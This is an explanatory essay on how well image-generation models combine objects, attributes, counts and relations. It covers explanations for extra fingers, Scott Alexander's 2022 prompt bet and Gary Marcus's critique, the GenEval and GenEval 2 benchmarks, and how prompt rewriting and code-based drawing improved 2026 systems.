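Neither theory transfers easily to FLUX.1 or Stable Diffusion 3.5, where attention connects every patch of the image to every other at each step. Such a model could, in principle, adjust one finger to fit the other four. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a U-Net that has some attention layers, the typical match fell to 0.77, still well above the 0.48 for a denoiser that only reproduces training pictures. In many cases the formula produced a jumble of patches, while the network drew a recognisable object in the same place with similar colours. Attention therefore seems to provide some of the coordination between patches that the formula lacks.

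Global attention doesn't guarantee correct counts. Fu and colleagues also found wrong numbers of fingers in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images, and the errors changed with the sampling method much as they did in their small model. A model may have global attention but make little use of it. *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion still produces coherent, good-looking pictures when each cell can attend only to a 13-by-13 window of cells. In the U-Net's coarser layers, however, such a window covers most of the picture, and a coherent picture can still contain a six-fingered hand.

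*On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports that the attention patterns of a small transformer look similar for different input images. If the same is true of large models, their attention may depend more on fixed patterns than on what a particular picture already contains. This doesn't make a transformer local, because a fixed pattern can still carry information from distant parts of the image, such as another finger.

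Interpolation doesn't depend on locality, since any smooth network could blur a jump between groups. This makes the explanation easier to apply to large models, but it is harder to test on them because nobody can list the separate groups in billions of web pictures. Aithal and colleagues offer it only as a hypothesis for large models.

Researchers could make a more direct comparison by training the same transformer twice on five-fingered hands, once with full attention and once with attention limited to a small window in every layer. If locality is the main cause of extra fingers, full attention should remove most of them. If it doesn't, the researchers could add photographs of intermediate poses to the training data, which should help if the extra fingers come from gaps between groups of similar hands.

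## The 2022 bet on compositional prompts and the systems that followed

Researchers can test a small model on combinations they left out of its training data, but outsiders can't do this with commercial systems. The public argument about those systems has therefore relied on prompts that seem too odd to have occurred in training. The blogger Scott Alexander made a well-known bet on such prompts in June 2022.

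### Five prompts and a hundred dollars

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had just released. The pictures contained most of what he asked for, wrongly combined. He guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most of these problems, probably within months. A reader called Vitor replied that they went to the heart of the matter, because solving them required an internal model of the world. The two bet $100 on five prompts, paraphrased here from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*:

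1. Stained glass: a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. Oil painting: a man in a factory looks at a cat in a top hat.
3. Digital art: a child rides through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
4. 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball.

On June 1, 2025, the best available image model would make ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements. The pictures could show robots instead of people, since some models refused to draw humans.

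Alexander based his bet mainly on how language models had improved, rather than on how image models work. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he gave a newer version of GPT-3 questions that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had used to show the failings of GPT-2 and the original GPT-3. It correctly answered five to seven of the nine questions that GPT-2 had failed and, by Alexander's scoring, four and a half of the six that the original GPT-3 had failed. For each of the nine, he also tried a similar question in case OpenAI had patched Marcus's examples by hand. He expected newer image models to fix DALL-E 2's errors in the same way.

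### A victory claimed too early

Three months later Alexander announced that he had won. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* credits Google's Imagen with three prompts and another Google model, Parti, with two. (Parti got a third one right in its eleventh picture.)

The data-labelling company Surge AI had ten people judge Imagen's pictures. Most accepted the best pictures of the cat, and they split evenly over a llama with something like a globe on its rear. Nobody thought any of the robots looked like a farmer. Another twenty people compared Imagen's pictures with DALL-E 2's and preferred DALL-E 2 on two of the five prompts, although Alexander had given it no successes. He withdrew the claim and added it to his public list of mistakes, according to Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen*, a page about Surge AI's founder.

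| Date | System | Prompts passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 4 (a reader), 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Progress was slower than many people expected. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance at 90%, but Surge AI's retest, *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, found DALL-E 3 one prompt short of winning. The reader who tested Imagen 3 in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counted only the raven prompt as a failure, but Alexander also rejected the fox prompt because he saw no lipstick.

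GPT-4o gave a less disputable result, producing all five scenes on the first try. Gwern accepted an orange-looking ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, and he agreed that Alexander had won.

### The case against

Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had been arguing the opposite since 2022. In their analysis of DALL-E 2 with Scott Aaronson, they used fourteen prompts that they had deliberately made harder than the ones then in circulation. For five of the prompts, at least one of ten pictures fully satisfied the request, which counts as a success under the rule of Alexander's bet. But all ten pictures were never correct for the same prompt, so DALL-E 2 would have failed all fourteen under a rule that required reliability.

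Marcus thinks the second rule is the relevant one. In a June 2022 passage about language models that Astral Codex Ten (2022) quotes, he granted that a correct answer to any given example had become more likely, but he did not think this settled anything. *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, his reply to the first claim of victory, compares past solutions to compositionality with Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. Such systems might get 60% on some task, he wrote, but they never master it.

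Alexander declared victory again in July 2025, and Marcus replied a day later in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He accepted that Alexander had won the bet and that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but disputed Alexander's inference from five prompts that AI had mastered composition in images. The prompts had been public for three years, so a company could have trained on them or on variations of them. Marcus also gave GPT-4o a prompt of his own, for five characters in a row on a stage: a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In one picture the person had both arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had a wheel. Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

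Most of the errors Marcus describes concern the parts of a single object, like FLUX.1's round wheels on a bicycle that should have had square ones. A model could make these errors even if it combined whole objects perfectly. Marcus also chose his examples because GPT-4o failed on them, which biases the result against the model as surely as picking the best of ten pictures biases it in the model's favor.

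Davis's own tests are better evidence because he reused old prompts, including some he had first tried on DALL-E 2 in 2022. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), on his New York University pages, reports that ChatGPT had "very substantially improved" since November 2024, when it failed on eleven examples. Davis allowed three attempts and described the error after each failure, so the test measured how well ChatGPT corrected its mistakes as well as how well it drew.

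### What five prompts can show

If a model gets a prompt right in a share $p$ of its pictures, the chance that at least one of ten is right is

$$q=1-(1-p)^{10}$$

and the chance of passing at least three of five equally hard prompts is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}q^k(1-q)^{5-k}$$

| Right per picture | At least one of ten right | Wins the bet | Would win with one picture per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
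| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |

A model that was wrong nine times out of ten would therefore probably have been enough to win the bet. A commenter on Marcus's blog who says he made the bet wrote that he noticed this problem shortly afterwards but would not try to pull out.

GPT-4o's result is much stronger than the bet required. If "first try" means one picture per prompt, a model that is right half the time would get all five right only 3% of the time. A model that is right about 55% of the time would do so 5% of the time. So GPT-4o probably handled prompts like these more often than not, assuming it hadn't trained on them.

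Alexander's follow-up is more informative about that proviso than Marcus's prompt is. He asked GPT-4o for a fox with lipstick, a red basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a given headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. Nearly all of these elements come from the five prompts GPT-4o had just passed, but it couldn't get the whole scene quite right. It could evidently produce the individual elements, and the difficulty came from combining more of them in one image.

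Alexander compares this to a person who has to remember a long request after hearing it once, though he admits the comparison is imperfect because the model has the prompt available the whole time. He sees no sharp line between matching patterns and understanding, only shallower and deeper patterns. Marcus wants a system that works for any combination of familiar parts. Both can accept that models now succeed more often, so deciding between their views requires testing many prompts that have a controlled number of parts and weren't chosen because they succeed or fail.

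### Why the old GenEval stopped working

The usual test of this kind was *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), which has 553 short prompts and uses an object detector to check the pictures. The detector was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each picture from eight models, and found that the detector was wrong more often about pictures from newer models.

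| Model | GenEval's score | People's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 69.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift. Dining tables in COCO usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them, and the detector missed the table in a correct picture that showed it differently. It also mistook a toothbrush above a bus for a bird. The rule for positions causes separate errors. A picture of a suitcase under a table tends to fail because the two objects overlap in the image.

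When a language model had rewritten the prompts in more detail, people accepted 96.7% of Gemini's pictures, so the test can barely measure further progress. Some newer GenEval results are hard to explain without this correction. *Mage-Flow* (2026) reports a score of 71% for Google's Nano Banana Pro on counting up to four objects, while *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reports 72% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which was released more than a year earlier. *EPIC* (2026), which proposes a way of controlling generation, reports that GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 may be too lenient, but people's judgments of other models also suggest that GenEval rejects correct pictures.

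The drift doesn't explain away the early models' failures. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the total error is about five points, far too small to turn its poor results on position into good ones.

### GenEval 2: more parts, fewer correct pictures

The replacement has 800 prompts assembled at random from 40 objects, 18 attributes such as colours and materials, nine relations, and the numbers two to seven. Kamath and colleagues count each object, attribute, relation and number as one "atom", and each prompt has three to ten. "Two metal toys" has three. A ten-atom prompt describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants, and few such scenes can have appeared in the training data.

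People checked every atom in the pictures generated for half the prompts. The table gives the share of atoms that were right when the models received the prompts as written. "Position" covers relations such as *behind*, and "verb" covers *chasing*, *playing with* and *jumping over*.

| Model | Attribute | Number | Position | Verb | Whole prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 70% | 52% | 40% | 56% | 14% |
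| FLUX.1[dev] | 68% | 56% | 37% | 44% | 15% |
| Qwen-Image | 86% | 70% | 60% | 71% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 91% | 70% | 70% | 87% | 31% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, a Google system from 2025, drew the right objects 99% of the time but was weaker at getting their numbers and positions right. Qwen-Image was as good at numbers but worse at relations between objects.

Counting the atoms in each prompt lets us test whether longer prompts are harder only because they offer more chances to go wrong. Gemini got 84.4% of all atoms right. If it got each atom right with that probability, independently of the others, it would get every atom in an $n$-atom prompt right with probability $0.844^n$.

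| Atoms in the prompt | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's correct pictures | 58% | 58% | 42% | 36% | 18% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| $0.844^n$ | 60% | 51% | 43% | 36% | 31% | 26% | 22% | 18% |

Up to six atoms, a prediction that treats the atoms as independent is very close to Gemini's actual results. From seven on, Gemini does worse than predicted. Each level has only fifty pictures, so the figures are rough, but Gemini falls below the prediction at all four of these levels.

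Gemini seems to handle each part of a prompt less well when there are more parts. Harder atoms in longer prompts probably don't explain the whole drop, because multiplying Gemini's average rates for the skills in the flamingo prompt gives about 22%, far above the 4% it scored with ten atoms. This suggests that Gemini lacks a general rule for attaching a colour or a number to an object, since such a rule should work whatever else the prompt mentions. But it is unlikely to have only memorised familiar scenes, because it got 58% of randomly assembled ones right.

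An automatic version of the test has a vision-language model answer one question per atom. The score for a picture is the geometric mean of the probabilities $P(a_i)$ that the model gives to the $N$ correct answers:

$$\text{score}=\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i)\Big)^{1/N}$$

This scoring method is more lenient than human judgment. A picture that scores 0.99 on nine atoms and 0.01 on a tenth still gets 0.63 overall, although it is wrong. Gemini's automatic score is 44.6, against 31.0 from people, so automatic and human scores shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

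### The systems of 2026

Among the tests of newer commercial systems, *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) is the hardest. Its creators wrote 801 prompts with the help of AI and made all of them deliberately hard. One asks for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. To score an image, a program has a vision-language model mark the relevant objects and lines, then counts or measures them. An image passes the strict score only if it meets every hard condition. In a check of the evaluation, its results matched people's answers on 95% of the questions.

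| System | Quantity and precision | Space and 3D | Consistency across the picture | Hidden computation | All nine skills |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google, 2025) | 17.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro (ByteDance, 2026) | 10.4% | 9.9% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 15.1% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 (OpenAI, 2026) | 13.2% | 18.4% | 9.8% | 6.5% | 14.9% |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3% | 12.5% | 27.2% | 55.8% | 33.0% |
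| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% | 40.5% |

The quantity prompts include requests for up to 35 objects, as well as exact ratios, angles and instrument readings, so the 17.1% score doesn't measure counting alone. It does mean that these systems' reliability with a few objects doesn't extend to precise quantities in general.

**Relations.** The spatial prompts ask for much more than a cat to the left of a dog, such as correct three-point perspective. *Mage-Flow* reports that Nano Banana Pro scored 86% for simple positions on the old GenEval and GPT-Image-1 scored 75%. The true figures are probably higher because of the drift.

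The same source reports scores on DPG-Bench, a test with long descriptions, of 88.6 for Seedream 4.0, 87.2 for Nano Banana Pro and 85.2 for GPT-Image-1. These aren't directly comparable with the 4% on GenEval 2 for ten atoms, because DPG-Bench gives credit for each part that is right. Janus-Pro, an open model with seven billion parameters, scores 84.2, so the test barely separates strong systems from weaker ones.

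GenOlympiad's low scores partly reflect how its makers chose the prompts, and they don't measure performance on ordinary requests. The evaluation also excludes pictures whose objects it can't mark reliably, which are more common with weaker models. Comparisons between releases are more trustworthy. GPT-Image-1, OpenAI's name for the image generator that came with GPT-4o, scores 5.2%, although the same technology passed all five of Alexander's prompts. OpenAI's three later versions score 6.0%, 10.2% and 14.9%.

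### What changed between the prompt and the picture

Several changes to image systems since 2022 could explain their progress, and not all of them concern the denoiser, the part that draws the image. Richer training captions affect the denoiser, and the comparison by Esser and colleagues confirmed that they help. Using a language model as the text encoder changes what the denoiser receives. Qwen-Image has such an encoder and beats FLUX.1[dev] on every skill in GenEval 2, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to credit the encoder alone.

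A language model can also handle part of the task by rewriting the prompt before the image model draws. *PE-OPSD* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to rewrite GenEval's prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, without changing the image model.

| Skill | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 22% | 60% |
| Colours on the right objects | 47% | 64% |
| Counting | 61% | 63% |

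A rewriter may help with position by replacing a relation between two objects with a place for each. In one example that Kamath and colleagues gave their rewriter, a bus is "on the left side of the scene" and a microwave is on the right. FLUX.1's features for "left" and "right" seem suited to this kind of instruction because they mainly control areas of the picture. A rewriter can't do the same for a count unless it specifies a place for every object.

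Rewriting the prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score on GenOlympiad. The largest gain was in hidden computation, where the rewriter can work out, for example, which numbers dice should show, so the image model only has to draw them. The strict score for space and 3D fell, although Hu and colleagues describe the effect there as a very limited gain. Another rewriter, PromptEnhancer, hardly changed the overall score, so adding words to a prompt isn't enough by itself to improve results.

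GPT-6 Astra takes this division of labour furthest. It wrote a web page whose code draws the picture, so a loop can place 35 objects without a denoiser having to track them. GPT-4.1 rated the pictures less attractive, at 4.61 out of ten, compared with 5.51 for GPT-Image-2.5.

Other methods check the picture after drawing it. The simplest makes several pictures and has a vision-language model choose the best, which automates the generous rule of Alexander's bet. If a model is right 30% of the time and the judge never errs, five attempts raise that to 83%. A system can also describe the error and draw again, as Davis did by hand with ChatGPT. External control seems to help most with counting. *OmniHarness* (2026), a control program for existing image models, has its largest reported lead on GenEval 2 in counting, where it beats the best competitor by 19.2 points.

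Researchers can switch these aids on and off in open models, but usually not in commercial services. According to davidyat.es' *Adventures in pixel space* (2025), GPT-4o's image generation is part of the language model itself. In *Fun with GPT-4o image generation*, OpenAI's Greg Brockman calls it "native", which leaves open whether the system plans a layout, rewrites the request or discards failed attempts. OpenAI and Google haven't disclosed enough about GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana Pro for outsiders to tell whether the image component is responsible for a correct picture. The same is true of the five pictures that won the bet. They are evidence that a system containing a capable language model can follow such prompts, which is close to what Alexander predicted, but they don't establish that a denoiser learned to combine concepts.
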